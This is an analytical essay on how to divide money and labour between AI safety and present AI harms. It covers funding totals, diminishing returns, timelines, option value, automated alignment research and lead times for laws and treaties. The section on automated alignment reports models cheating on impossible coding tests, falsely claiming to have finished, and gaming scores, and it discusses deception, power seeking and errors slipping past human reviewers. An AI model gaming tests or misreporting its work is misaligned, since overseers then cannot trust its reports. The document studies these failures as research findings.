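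The company figure of 373 comes from the London firm Glass.ai, which searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles after the companies declined to give numbers. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* compares this figure with a total workforce of more than 11,000. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimate too low, but none offered a better one. Even so, Glass.ai estimated that Anthropic has 119 safety staff, while the 2025 count had guessed 40. Replacing the earlier guesses for these companies with the Glass.ai figure would raise the total from about 1,100 to nearly 1,400. Some of the 373 work on present harms, such as chatbots that send users into psychosis, so a count of only those working to prevent catastrophe would be smaller.

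The money totals come from adding up the table in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated guide for people seeking or giving grants. Manifund warns that many of its figures are best guesses and that some money appears twice, when one funder gives through another. The $250 million expected from the OpenAI Foundation is Manifund's own estimate. By November the foundation had not published a list of the grants, which come from a programme that also covers AI's effects on young people. The $100 million from Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, is an upper limit for all its causes, including animal welfare. The totals exclude what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

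More than half of the 2026 money comes from one organisation, Coefficient Giving. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

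None of these figures covers the money and labour devoted to present harms. The ten philanthropies that promised more than $200 million for such work in 2023 account for only a small part of it. The total would also include consumer-protection agencies, equality and data-protection regulators, courts that hear claims about AI, and the compliance staff of the banks, employers and websites that use it. A comparison of charities alone would leave all of these out. Most of these people spend only part of their time on AI, so the total depends heavily on how one divides their hours. If 100,000 compliance officers each gave AI 2 per cent of their time, they would amount to 2,000 full-time staff, more than either count of the safety field.

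### When the next dollar is worth less

The first people to work on a problem usually take the easiest and most useful tasks, and later ones get less done for the same money. A simple way to express this is to suppose that the benefit of spending *x* on a problem is

*a* · ln(*x*),

where ln is the natural logarithm and *a* is a number that combines scale and tractability. Every doubling of *x* then adds the same benefit, about 0.69*a*. Going from $100 million to $200 million does as much good as going from $1 billion to $2 billion. The value of the next dollar is the slope of this curve,

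*a*/*x*,

so it is worth a tenth as much when the field already has $1 billion as when it has $100 million.

On this model, the growth in safety funding from $570 million to $1.85 billion in one year cut the value of the next dollar by more than two-thirds. Many forecasts of transformative AI moved earlier during that year. The lower value of extra safety funding is a reason to prioritise present harms, and this reason does not depend on timelines being longer.

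It does not settle where the next dollar should go, because that depends on the size of both fields. The table below gives the value of the next dollar spent on present harms as a multiple of its value against catastrophe, assuming that *a* is the same for both fields. The figures for catastrophe are the totals above, but those for present harms are only assumptions.

| Assumed yearly spending on present harms | Using 2025 safety grants | Using 2026 safety grants |
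|---|---|---|
| $200 million | 2.8 | 9.3 |
| $2 billion | 0.28 | 0.93 |
| $20 billion | 0.03 | 0.09 |

If spending on present harms is $200 million, the next dollar does nine times as much good there as it would against catastrophe. If counting regulators, courts and compliance teams brings that spending to $20 billion, the next dollar does eleven times as much good against catastrophe as it would against present harms. Including the companies' safety teams changes the result less. At a guess of $1 million a year for each of the 373 people, they would raise spending on catastrophe to about $2.2 billion and the 9.3 in the table to 11.

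The value of *a* could also differ enormously. A planner might think that preventing an AI catastrophe would do a thousand times as much good as ending AI fraud, but that a given rise in spending would solve a thousand times less of the problem. These judgements cancel out, so *a* is the same for both. Someone who thinks alignment is ten times more tractable than that would multiply the value of catastrophe work by ten, which would reverse the first row of the table.

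The wider count can also mislead, because what matters is how much effort already goes into the specific work a grant would fund. A bank's compliance department may do a lot to prevent discrimination in lending, but it does nothing for a teenager whose classmates have made sexual images of her. Help for such victims might receive very little, even within a field worth $20 billion. Similarly, most safety money could go to studying language models while hardly anybody works out how to verify a treaty. Comparing specific projects is therefore safer than comparing whole fields.

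The model can also fail for small budgets. A testing body with two staff may achieve nothing until it can afford ten staff and a laboratory, so its first dollars are worth less than its later ones.

### Evidence from the margin

The best check on the model is to see what funders turn down. In 2026 grantmaking.ai, a new programme run within Manifund, received 581 applications, endorsed 91 and funded 33 of those with a total of $1 million. If the other 58 wanted the same average grant of about $30,000, funding them all would have cost another $1.8 million. That suggests good small projects were still short of money in a year when the field was getting more than ever. A reviewer's endorsement is only a prediction, however, and does not show that a project would have reduced the risk.

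Larger funders are more often short of people than of money. Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main thing stopping it from doing more, and that the field has more promising projects than people to work on them. An extra dollar given to such an organisation may go unspent for a while, whereas an experienced grantmaker could start putting money to use at once. The value of money and the value of labour therefore need separate estimates, each with its own *x*.

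The value of extra labour also depends on who supplies it. Training fellowships in AI safety were due to train between 2,000 and 2,500 people in 2026, about twice the number who had worked in the field the year before. Senior researchers who could supervise them remained scarce, so another beginner probably adds much less than another supervisor. A foundation that pays for more beginners without more supervisors may be funding something that is no longer very neglected.

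### How many will join before the danger arrives

This year's spending is the right *x* for this year's fraud, which does its damage now, but not for a catastrophe in 2046. If safety research accumulates, *x* should be all the work people will have done by the time they need it, and a longer timeline leaves room for much more of that work.

Suppose that 1,100 people work on AI safety now. Technical staff numbers have grown by about 21 per cent a year since 2010. The table shows the total person-years of work from now until transformative AI arrives, first with no growth in staff and then with the whole field growing at that rate.

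| Arrival | No growth | 21 per cent growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| In 5 years | 5,500 | 8,300 |
| In 10 years | 11,000 | 30,000 |
| In 20 years | 22,000 | 232,000 |

If the field stays the same size, moving the date from ten years away to twenty halves the value of an extra person-year now. If the field keeps growing, the value falls by almost seven-eighths, because many more people work in it during the extra decade. So a problem that looks neglected today may not be neglected over the whole period. This is the best argument that longer timelines justify putting present harms first, and it does not require caring less about the future.

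It has two weaknesses. One is that people do not know the arrival date. Suppose arrival in five years and in twenty years are equally likely. The planner has to average the *value* of an extra person-year across the two cases, and that value is 28 times higher in the first, where few others will have time to help. The early case therefore accounts for more than 95 per cent of the total. If the chance of early arrival falls from 50 to 25 per cent, the value of extra work falls by nearly half. But if the median moves later while the chance of arrival in the next five years stays the same, the value hardly changes. Metaculus users moved their forecast in roughly that way during 2025.

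The other weakness is that the field's growth depends partly on the forecast. Coefficient Giving gives shorter timelines as the first reason for its urgency, though it thinks most of its work would be worth doing under long timelines too. If forecasts moved later again, donors might give less and fewer people might join. With growth of 5 per cent a year, the field would do about 36,000 person-years of work over twenty years, not much more than the 30,000 it would do in ten years at its present growth rate. Longer timelines would then leave the problem about as neglected as before. A planner who cuts safety funding on the assumption that others will join later should have some reason to expect this.

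The size of *a* still matters more than any of this. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) guessed that each year of alignment research lowers the risk from superintelligence by about one percentage point, starting from 50 per cent. He expected roughly steady progress because more researchers and more relevant AI systems to study would offset diminishing returns. The logarithmic model also gives steady progress when total effort grows at a constant rate. At 21 per cent growth, the logarithm of total effort rises by about 0.19 a year, so his guess implies that *a* is about 5.2 percentage points.

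A hundred extra person-years would then lower the risk by about 0.017 percentage points if superintelligence is ten years away (5.2 × 100/30,000). With eight billion lives at stake, that would prevent 1.4 million deaths on average. If superintelligence is twenty years away, the figure is about 180,000. Few programmes against present harms could match either number. But McAleese called his estimates very uncertain, and nobody has measured how much a year of research lowers the risk. If he was a thousand times too optimistic, the figures become 1,400 and 180, and a good programme against fraud or abuse might well do more good. Ten extra years change the result about eightfold, but the estimate of how much research lowers the risk could easily be wrong by more than that.

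### What early work leaves for later

One reply to the point about future recruits is that people who start early have more influence, because in a growing field they do a larger share of the total work. A reader of Toby Ord's 2014 article on the subject for the Global Priorities Project made this argument. Another reader answered that this share is worth less than it seems, because whoever takes the easy problems leaves only harder ones for everyone else. Later people achieve less, so the reader expected the two effects to cancel out.

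The model supports the second reader. Suppose a field has done 1,000 person-years of work and will do another 9,000 before the danger arrives. An extra 100 person-years now looks like a 10 per cent increase, worth 0.095*a* (ln 1.1). By the time the danger arrives, it has raised the total only from 10,000 to 10,100, which is worth 0.01*a*. About nine-tenths of the apparent gain disappears because later researchers would have solved most of those easy problems anyway.

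Early work keeps its value if it changes what the later people do. Ord called this "course setting" and argued that, when a field is moving in the wrong direction, changing course does more good the sooner it happens. In the same example, the early 100 person-years would recover the full 0.095*a* if they made the later 9,000 ten per cent more effective. They might do so by finding out which approaches fail, or by building a test that everyone else uses. Early work can also bring in later workers. The second reader accepted that possibility but doubted it would apply to AI safety.

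Some evidence suggests that a small group can influence the direction of a field. Coefficient Giving credits Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, with pioneering work on models that act as if they share their developers' aims when they do not. It also credits Redwood with pioneering work on AI control, or limiting the damage a model can do even if it is misaligned. In 2026 Coefficient Giving's staff recommended giving Redwood more than $70 million over two years. However, this is a funder praising its own grantee, and it does not show what others would have done without Redwood. Influence can also do harm. If early work leads later researchers in a direction that makes them 2 per cent less effective, the field loses 180 person-years, more than the 100 spent on the early work.

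Ord did not think most early research would have such influence. He thought it quite plausible that specific research in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, since it might address the wrong risk or duplicate work that others would do with better tools. He recommended spending the following decade mainly on setting direction and building the field, and leaving most research on specific risks until afterwards. At the time, the median expert expected roughly human-level AI in 2040. The decade Ord described ended in 2024, and his own median for transformative AI is now 2038, so even someone who accepted his case for waiting would have less reason to wait now.

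## Which alignment research to start early

Alignment research ranges from experiments that take an afternoon to mathematics that may take decades, so a planner has to decide which kinds can wait. Ord's 2014 essay is still a good place to start because it separates the reasons for working early from the reasons for working late.

The main reason to wait is what Ord calls *nearsightedness*. The further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help against it. Ord imagines a researcher who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer. She might then discover that the greater danger lay elsewhere, that work on regulation would have achieved more, or that mainstream AI researchers would have solved her problem anyway. She would have done more good by working later. Mainly for this reason, Ord estimates that specific early research is worth perhaps less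 than a tenth as much as later research.

Against this he sets four reasons for starting early.

| Reason | Why early work is worth more | Ord's example |
|---|---|---|
| Course setting | A field that corrects its direction sooner wastes less effort | Moving people from one specialised risk to more general work |
| Self-improvement | Lasting skills pay off for longer | Taking a degree at the start of a career |
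| Growth | Early recruits bring in later ones | An hour of movement building that yields a hundred hours of later work |
| Serial depth | Some stages must follow one another, and adding people cannot hurry them | Building a skyscraper one storey at a time |

Ord thought that work on growth or course setting might produce ten times as much value if done early. If specific research loses nine-tenths of its value when done early, the right kind of early work could be a hundred times as valuable as the wrong kind. Money and political influence also keep their value well, since people can redirect them once they understand the danger better.

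Serial depth is the reason for starting early that bears most directly on research, and Ord was least certain of it. If each result depends on the one before, hiring ten times as many people in the last year will not make up for a late start. But the business examples he knew of involved a couple of years at most, which does not justify starting decades ahead. He still wanted people to do some specific research early to find out whether the danger was real, win academic respect and give a new movement something to gather around. He later added Owen Cotton-Barratt's point that early research also hedges against the danger coming soon.

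### The value of a small start

Ord's reasons support opposite conclusions, and a planner who cannot tell which are stronger may prefer a step that postpones the main decision. Economists call the worth of such a step its *option value*. The idea goes back to two 1974 papers about the environment, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Henry's *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*.

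The usual illustration is a forest that a landowner could clear for farming. She knows what the crops would be worth, but may not learn for years what the forest is worth. She can delay clearing it but cannot undo it. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, gives an example in which keeping the forest is worth either 320 or 60, and clearing it after a wait is worth 140. If the two outcomes are equally likely, committing to keep the forest forever is worth 190 on average. Waiting and then choosing is worth 230, because she keeps the forest in the good case and clears it in the bad one. She gains the extra 40 only if she learns the forest's value before she has to choose.

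Both sides of the AI dispute can use this argument. Putting off an expensive safety programme leaves the money free for other uses if the danger never comes, but putting off all preparation may mean losing the chance to prepare. The OECD describes the same conflict over climate change, where the money spent on prevention may be unrecoverable and the warming may be irreversible. A small early programme can sometimes protect against both wasting money and losing the chance to prepare.

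Suppose that a danger would cost 1,000 and has a 20 per cent chance of arriving. A full research programme costs 100. If it begins only when the danger arrives, it averts 20 per cent of the loss. If a *seed programme* costing 10 has already worked out the basic ideas, tests and tools, the full programme averts 60 per cent. The planner can wait to see whether the danger is coming before she pays for the full programme. If *p* is the probability of the danger, her three plans are worth

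- waiting: *p*(200 − 100) = 100*p*
- paying for the seed and the full programme now: 600*p* − 110
- paying for the seed now and deciding on the rest later: *p*(600 − 100) − 10 = 500*p* − 10.

| Plan | Value if *p* is 20 per cent | Value if *p* is 50 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 20 | 50 |
| Seed and full programme now | 10 | 190 |
| Seed now, decide later | 90 | 240 |

Suppose timelines lengthen, and the chance of the danger arriving within her planning period falls from 50 to 20 per cent. The large early commitment loses almost all its value and becomes worse than waiting, as it is at any probability below 22 per cent. The seed is still the best plan. It costs 10 and adds 400*p*, so it beats waiting whenever the probability is above 2.5 per cent. A planner can therefore accept that longer timelines count against a big programme today and still have no reason to cancel the small one.

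The example favours the seed by assuming that a tenth of the programme's cost triples the programme's effect. But a much smaller improvement would be enough. At a probability of 20 per cent, the seed is worth its cost if it raises the share of the loss averted from 20 to 25 per cent. The OECD reports a similar finding from a study of forests in Costa Rica, where option value justified keeping more forest but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth.

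Nearsightedness is a bigger threat to the result. If the seed has only a one in ten chance of addressing the right problem, seeding is worth 18 at a probability of 20 per cent, slightly less than waiting. The break-even chance at that probability is one in eight. At 50 per cent, the same seed would be worth 60, compared with 50 for waiting. Ord's guess that early research might be worth a tenth as much as later research is therefore close to the point where even a small early start stops being worthwhile.

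Seeding and deciding later also depends on the planner getting enough warning. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out that delay can miss a window of opportunity, and that it helps only if the later decision will be better informed or the action more useful by then. If *p* is 50 per cent and half the time the danger arrives too suddenly for anyone to start the full programme, seeding and deciding later is worth 115, while funding the full programme now is still worth 190. Someone who expects little warning therefore has a good reason to fund more than seeds now.

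### What became of earlier research

We can't calculate how often alignment research started early addresses the right problem. We have a little evidence from past research that people began before they knew what advanced AI would look like.

The most successful case is learning from human preferences. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short clips of an AI system's behaviour and asked which was better. Another model learned to predict their answers, and its predictions became the reward for training the system. With about 900 comparisons, the researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task that is hard to specify in code. Paul Christiano, who led the OpenAI team, writes in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that some of its members then started working on using the results in production. The method, now known as reinforcement learning from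 human feedback, helped turn language models into chatbots such as ChatGPT.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) illustrates how current practice draws on this work. The researchers had AI agents look for training methods that would correct ten kinds of misbehaviour, and recorded which ideas the agents used. Against power seeking, 95 per cent of the methods used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The most common version, from 2023, does without the second model but descends directly from the 2017 method. It still learns from comparisons, but human judges play a smaller part, because most of the agents' methods used answers that the model under training had written itself.

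Christiano argues that people can hardly work on the harder alignment problems until someone has implemented the basic solutions, so the work has to be done in sequence. The history gives this some support, since researchers went from simulated robots to summarising text and then to general instructions. But that took about five years, including time spent waiting for better language models, and the team was working on systems that already existed. This makes it a good precedent for starting five years early on a problem researchers can test, but a poor one for starting thirty years early without any way to test the work.

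It's also hard to say how much difference the early start made. Companies had a commercial reason to make their models follow instructions, and one of them would probably have found a similar method before long. The method also made AI more useful, which attracted more money and competition and may have brought the danger closer. The seed in the example would lose its whole advantage over waiting if it raised the probability of the danger from 20 to 34 per cent. Few research programmes could have that large an effect, but an improvement that helps launch an industry might.

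Early research on *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a neural network, has influenced later work less directly. In the 2010s much of it examined programs that classify images, and researchers found parts of the network that responded to curves or to dogs' heads. Those findings are of little use for training a chatbot. The idea that a concept can correspond to a direction in a network's internal activity has been more useful. In 2024 researchers found that a single direction largely controls whether a language model refuses a request. The agents in the 2026 study edited this direction to make models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. Anthropic says the agents also adjusted models' internal activity to reduce sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever a user believes. But some of the credit for the idea belongs to ordinary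 research on language, which by 2013 had found directions for properties such as sex and verb tense.

The clearest disappointment is *agent foundations*, the mathematical study of idealised agents associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. Its researchers asked, for example, how an agent should reason about actions it will not take, and when two agents that can read each other's code would cooperate. MIRI later turned mainly to policy and public warnings, and its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky concluded that too little time was left for the research to be useful. None of the training techniques that Chen and colleagues single out comes from this mathematics. But the broader theoretical tradition has contributed something to practice. Theorists were writing about power seeking and deception, two of the ten failures in the study, long before anyone had a model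 to test for them.

The two explanations for what went wrong with agent foundations have opposite implications for a planner who now expects advanced AI to arrive later. If the research was sound but needed decades, longer timelines make it more attractive, perhaps more so than any other kind of alignment work. If the researchers were nearsighted, expecting machines built from explicit principles rather than language models, more time would mostly allow more work on the wrong problem. Both explanations are probably partly true. Some researchers still work on agent foundations, hoping that a good theory would apply to any agent, however it is built.

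These cases are a small sample, and tracing today's methods back to their origins turns up more successes than failures. The cases still suggest that an early idea is more likely to succeed when researchers can test it on an existing system, even a crude one. They do not show whether early work tripled the value of later work.

### Leaving the research to AI

A newer argument for waiting is that AI may soon do alignment research faster and more cheaply than people can. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reported on agents that studied how to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. The technical account of that work, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), found that the agents outperformed human researchers.

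In the August study, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each of the ten failures for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of published research, proposed a method, spent about half an hour training a small model with it and received a score. It then tried again, and could build on the other agents' findings. The agents could not copy behaviour from a stronger model. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that made the small model clearly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

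Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the failure. The best methods also improved results on tests the agents had never seen and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers also had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap, while the researchers' proposals averaged 20 per cent, although the best one came much closer. The comparison was uneven because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and prefer to see the agents as a source of promising methods for people to refine. The difference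 in price is harder to discount, since an agent cost about $4 an hour to run and the researchers were paid $150.

Chen and colleagues also had a weaker model align a stronger one, the arrangement that matters most for the future. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours on an early version of Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its alignment training. Its work closed 65 per cent of the gap on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. The result is impressive, but Sonnet 5 was training the model for that audit, and the two models were close in ability.

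If AI can do this for the failures that would matter in a catastrophe, the case for early work is weaker. In the example, a programme that began on arrival averted 20 per cent of the loss without a seed and 60 per cent with one. At a probability of 20 per cent, the seed would still be worth its cost until AI researchers could raise the first figure to 55 per cent on their own, which would mean replacing seven-eighths of the seed's contribution. AI may already do so when the task is to improve a model's score on an established test, and a funder who pays people for that work should ask why agents could not do it.

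The harder failures may be quite different. The study was first called *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but its later title limits the claim to well-characterised failures. The agents need a score to improve, and there is no score for a failure that nobody can yet measure. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements would last through a long period of further training on other tasks.

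In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) describe how automated alignment research could go wrong even if the AIs doing it are not trying to sabotage anything. They argue that much of alignment research consists of tasks that have no clear criterion of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One such task is deciding what an honesty test on today's model implies about a more capable model that nobody can safely test in the same way. Another is combining many uncertain results into a single judgement that a system is safe. If five tests each miss a dangerous model one time in ten, all five will miss it one time in 100,000 if their errors are independent, but might miss it nearly one time in ten if they share a mistaken assumption.

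AI could make such mistakes harder to catch. Training rewards research that looks right to human reviewers, so the remaining errors will tend to be ones reviewers overlook. Copies of one model may all make the same error. In most sciences a later experiment exposes the mistake, but in alignment research that experiment might be the release of a dangerous system. Current models already show some of these weaknesses. When given impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of samples.

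The August study is weak evidence against these worries. Its monitors found cheating in only 39 of 1,601 attempts, and most of those were agents resubmitting the same method in the hope of scoring higher by chance. But Chen and colleagues chose tasks with benchmarks partly because Bowkis and colleagues had argued that automating the harder kind would be dangerous.

The prospect of automating alignment research makes some early work more urgent, because people need to know how to check an AI's research before relying on it. Bowkis and colleagues consider two approaches. One is to train agents on tasks that people can check and rely on the skill carrying over to tasks they can't. The other, known as scalable oversight, is to improve human supervision, for example by dividing a difficult judgement into parts that people can assess. They think both have serious unsolved problems. People can start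 on these problems with today's models, and it would be unwise to leave them to an AI whose work nobody can yet check.

### Unfinished work as direction

Alignment research that people will never finish may still be useful to the AIs that take over the work. Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argues that an incomplete research agenda gives future AI something specific to work on. Without one, people would have to rely much more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. Nesov thinks this applies especially to subjects such as agent foundations, where humans working alone have no hope of practical results for decades.

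The August study tested part of this idea. In thirty runs, the agents started from a human researcher's proposal, and in another thirty they chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, which suggests that the agents didn't need a person to choose their direction. But all of them had read the human literature. In a separate test on sycophancy, removing the survey of that literature reduced the share of the gap closed from 29.4 to 20.7 per cent. Chen and colleagues call this only suggestive, because they ran each version once. The agents also stayed close to what they read, and 98 per cent of their methods for sycophancy used a single published technique.

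This supports Nesov's broader claim that human research shapes what AI researchers do, at least for well-studied problems. It is less encouraging for neglected problems, because if agents follow the dominant literature, a few papers on an unpopular theory may have little influence unless someone tells the agents to read them. A human proposal might matter more in a field with few papers than it did for sycophancy, but the study covered only failures that were already widely studied.

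Nikola Jurkovic, a reader of Nesov's essay, raised a more practical difficulty. An agenda will get nowhere unless someone decides to devote computing power to it, and he noted that the leaders of AI companies may not. He concluded that researchers who hope to hand their work over should make it credible to others, and should leave engineering-heavy projects until engineering is cheap. Another reader answered that outsiders could buy access to the best models. That was a reasonable reply in April 2025, but Anthropic has since restricted Claude Mythos, one of its most capable models, to a limited group of companies.

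The sharpest critic in the same discussion accepted that half a paper on decision theory is better than nothing, but guessed that short timelines make such work a tenth as useful. He also warned that a mistaken agenda could entrench bad ideas, and that researchers who enjoy theory have a motive to believe Nesov. Dividing the seed's benefit by ten would make it slightly worse than waiting at a probability of 20 per cent, so the argument cannot justify funding every unfinished theory. It works best for an agenda with clearly stated open problems and a stated way to recognise a solution.

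### Changing plans later

Oscar Delaney argues in *What timelines to act on* that it is easier to switch from plans for short timelines to plans for long ones than the other way round. People who prepare for early AI will have time to make new plans if it comes later than expected, but someone preparing for the 2040s may have no time to change course if it comes early. Other things being equal, this favours research that would be useful soon, even for a planner whose median estimate for AI's arrival is quite late.

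Delaney makes an exception for work that needs many years in sequence, such as building up a community of researchers, because nobody can rush it at the end. Suppose a line of theory has four stages of three years each. If it starts in 2026, it will be ready in 2038, which is Ord's median for transformative AI. If the planner first waits until 2031 to be sure that timelines are long, it will be ready in 2043, and extra money will not recover the five years. The planner can easily switch to long-term plans later only if those plans do not depend on an early start.

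Delaney leans towards planning for the date by which a forecaster sees a 30 per cent chance of arrival, which on Ord's forecast falls between 2031 and 2038. Delaney admits the considerations are hard to weigh, and thinks people should specialise, with staff at AI companies concentrating on very short timelines and school pupils on longer ones. A funder can likewise divide a research budget according to how each kind of work would fare if it started late.

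| Research | When to start | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ways to check alignment research done by AI | Now | People need them before they hand the research over, and can try them on today's models |
| Tests for failures that nobody can yet measure | Now | Automated researchers need a score to improve |
| Theory that needs many stages in sequence | Now, on a small scale | It cannot catch up later, but it may address the wrong problem |
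| Better training for failures with established tests | Now if it helps today's users, otherwise later | Agents can already do much of it cheaply |
| Large engineering projects for systems of unknown design | Later | The design may change, and AI may make the engineering cheaper |

Longer timelines mainly affect the last three rows. They strengthen the case for delaying large engineering projects and make it more likely that a long series of theoretical work will be finished in time. Better training against sycophancy or jailbreaks would protect people who use chatbots today, so a funder can judge it as work on present harms, whatever she believes about when transformative AI will arrive.

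## Counting back to decide when to build institutions

Laws, regulators and treaties, like some kinds of research, take shape in stages that must happen in order. Each has a *lead time*, the time between starting work on it and its taking effect. A planner who knows the lead time can subtract it from the date she needs protection to find the date by which she must start.

### The procedure

1. Choose the date by which the protection has to work.
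2. List the stages that come before it. For a law, these are usually political agreement, drafting, passage, staffing, technical standards and the start of enforcement.
3. Estimate how long each stage takes from similar cases, and add up the ones that must follow one another.
4. Subtract the total from the date. The result is the latest time to begin.

When stages run at the same time, only the longest adds to the lead time. Suppose agreement takes one year, drafting one and passage two. Staffing takes one year and standards take two, but both can start as soon as the law passes. Enforcement begins a year after the standards are ready. The lead time is seven years rather than eight, because staffing overlaps with the work on standards.

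The hardest step is choosing the date by which an institution must be ready. It usually has to be working before transformative AI arrives, since a rule about testing a system doesn't help once the system has escaped. The date also depends on how much risk of being late the planner accepts. Toby Ord gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving by 2031 and an even chance by 2038. On his forecast, an institution that takes seven years to build must be started by 2031 to have an even chance of being ready in time. For a four in five chance, it had to be started by 2024.

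### How long institutions have taken

A law can pass long before it starts protecting anyone. The European Commission, the European Union's executive, proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. The Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the later dates. Bans on certain practices applied from February 2025. Duties for makers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce those duties until August 2026.

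The rules for high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications or scores borrowers, are taking longest to take effect. Companies originally had to comply by August 2026, or by August 2027 for AI built into products such as lifts and medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved these dates to December 2027 and August 2028. It attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities.

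The standards alone show how far a timetable can slip. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, since updated), the Commission requested them in May 2023, and Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard in October 2026, 41 months after the request, and were still working on the rest. A planner who trusted the Act's original timetable would have been wrong by up to 16 months.

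Smaller projects can be much faster. A California state senator introduced a bill on catastrophic AI risk in February 2024, and the governor vetoed it that September. A year later he signed a narrower bill, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It took effect in January 2026. The British government announced a £100 million AI taskforce in April 2023, turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November, and published its first test results in May 2024. The institute was quick partly because it needed no new law, but it also had no legal power to make companies hand over their models.

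The time it takes to make a treaty varies even more. The Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, took effect in January 1989, seven years after countries began talks on protecting the layer. The Chemical Weapons Convention took 17 years from the first working group in Geneva to taking effect. More than four of those years came after countries began signing, because 65 of them had to ratify the treaty before it could take effect.

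| Institution | Count starts | Takes effect | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Safety Institute | Taskforce announced, April 2023 | First test results, May 2024 | 1 year 1 month |
| California's law on advanced AI | First bill, February 2024 | January 2026 | 1 year 11 months |
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Proposal, April 2021 | August 2025 | 4 years 3 months |
| EU AI Act, power to enforce those duties | Proposal, April 2021 | August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
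| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Proposal, April 2021 | December 2027 (planned) | 6 years 7 months |
| EU AI Act, AI in regulated products | Proposal, April 2021 | August 2028 (planned) | 7 years 3 months |
| Montreal Protocol | First treaty talks, January 1982 | January 1989 | 7 years |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Working group, 1980 | April 1997 | 17 years |

These figures depend on where the count starts. The Commission published a white paper on AI in February 2020, so the seven years for the EU Act leave out at least one year of preparation. The Montreal Protocol's lead time would be 15 years if counted from 1974, when chemists warned about damage to the ozone layer. Ending the count when a treaty enters into force may also understate the time needed, because the treaty may not yet have achieved its aim. Countries did not finish destroying their declared chemical weapons until 2023.

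The table also contains only projects that succeeded. Talks on checking compliance with the ban on biological weapons began in 1995 and collapsed in 2001, and the EU has shelved its plan for rules on AI liability. A planner who gives a treaty an even chance of ever being agreed should halve her estimate of the chance that it will be ready in time.

### How much a crisis can shorten the wait

Crises can make governments act much faster. The United States enacted a law creating a new agency for transport security ten weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and within about a year the agency had taken over passenger screening at more than 400 airports. This suggests that even staffing can be quick if money is no obstacle. But airport screeners need only weeks of training, and learning to test an advanced AI model for hidden dangers may take years.

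The ozone case is a better guide to how a crisis affects treaty-making. The discovery of a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica sped up a process that was already well under way. British scientists reported the hole in May 1985, and countries signed the Montreal Protocol 28 months later. When the report came out, countries had been in talks for three years and had signed a framework treaty two months earlier.

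The EU can also move quickly under a deadline. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the Commission published the package containing the Omnibus on 19 November 2025, and the law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk duties it postponed would have applied. Postponing duties is easier than creating them, but the same law added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, effective from December 2026. This new protection against a present harm took little more than a year because legislators could add it to an existing act.

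A planner can therefore hope that a crisis will shorten some stages, but she should not plan on that saving. The crisis has to come before the catastrophe and leave enough time to respond. A crisis also saves the most time where people have already drafted the rules and trained the staff.

### The 2033 example

Suppose a government begins building an institution in 2026 and needs seven years, about as long as the slowest parts of the EU Act. The institution would be ready in 2033, which is probably too late if the median forecast for transformative AI is 2031 but probably in time if it is 2038.

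The constant-chance model used earlier for near-term risk puts numbers on this. If the median is *m* years away and the institution needs *L* years, the chance that it will be ready first is

0.5^(*L*/*m*).

The table gives this chance for three lead times, first if work starts in 2026 and then if it starts five years later.

| Lead time | Median 2031 | Median 2038 | Median 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
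| 2 years (a state law) | 76%, falling to 38% | 89%, falling to 67% | 93%, falling to 77% |
| 7 years (the EU Act) | 38%, falling to 19% | 67%, falling to 50% | 77%, falling to 65% |
| 17 years (the chemical weapons treaty) | 9%, falling to 5% | 37%, falling to 28% | 54%, falling to 45% |

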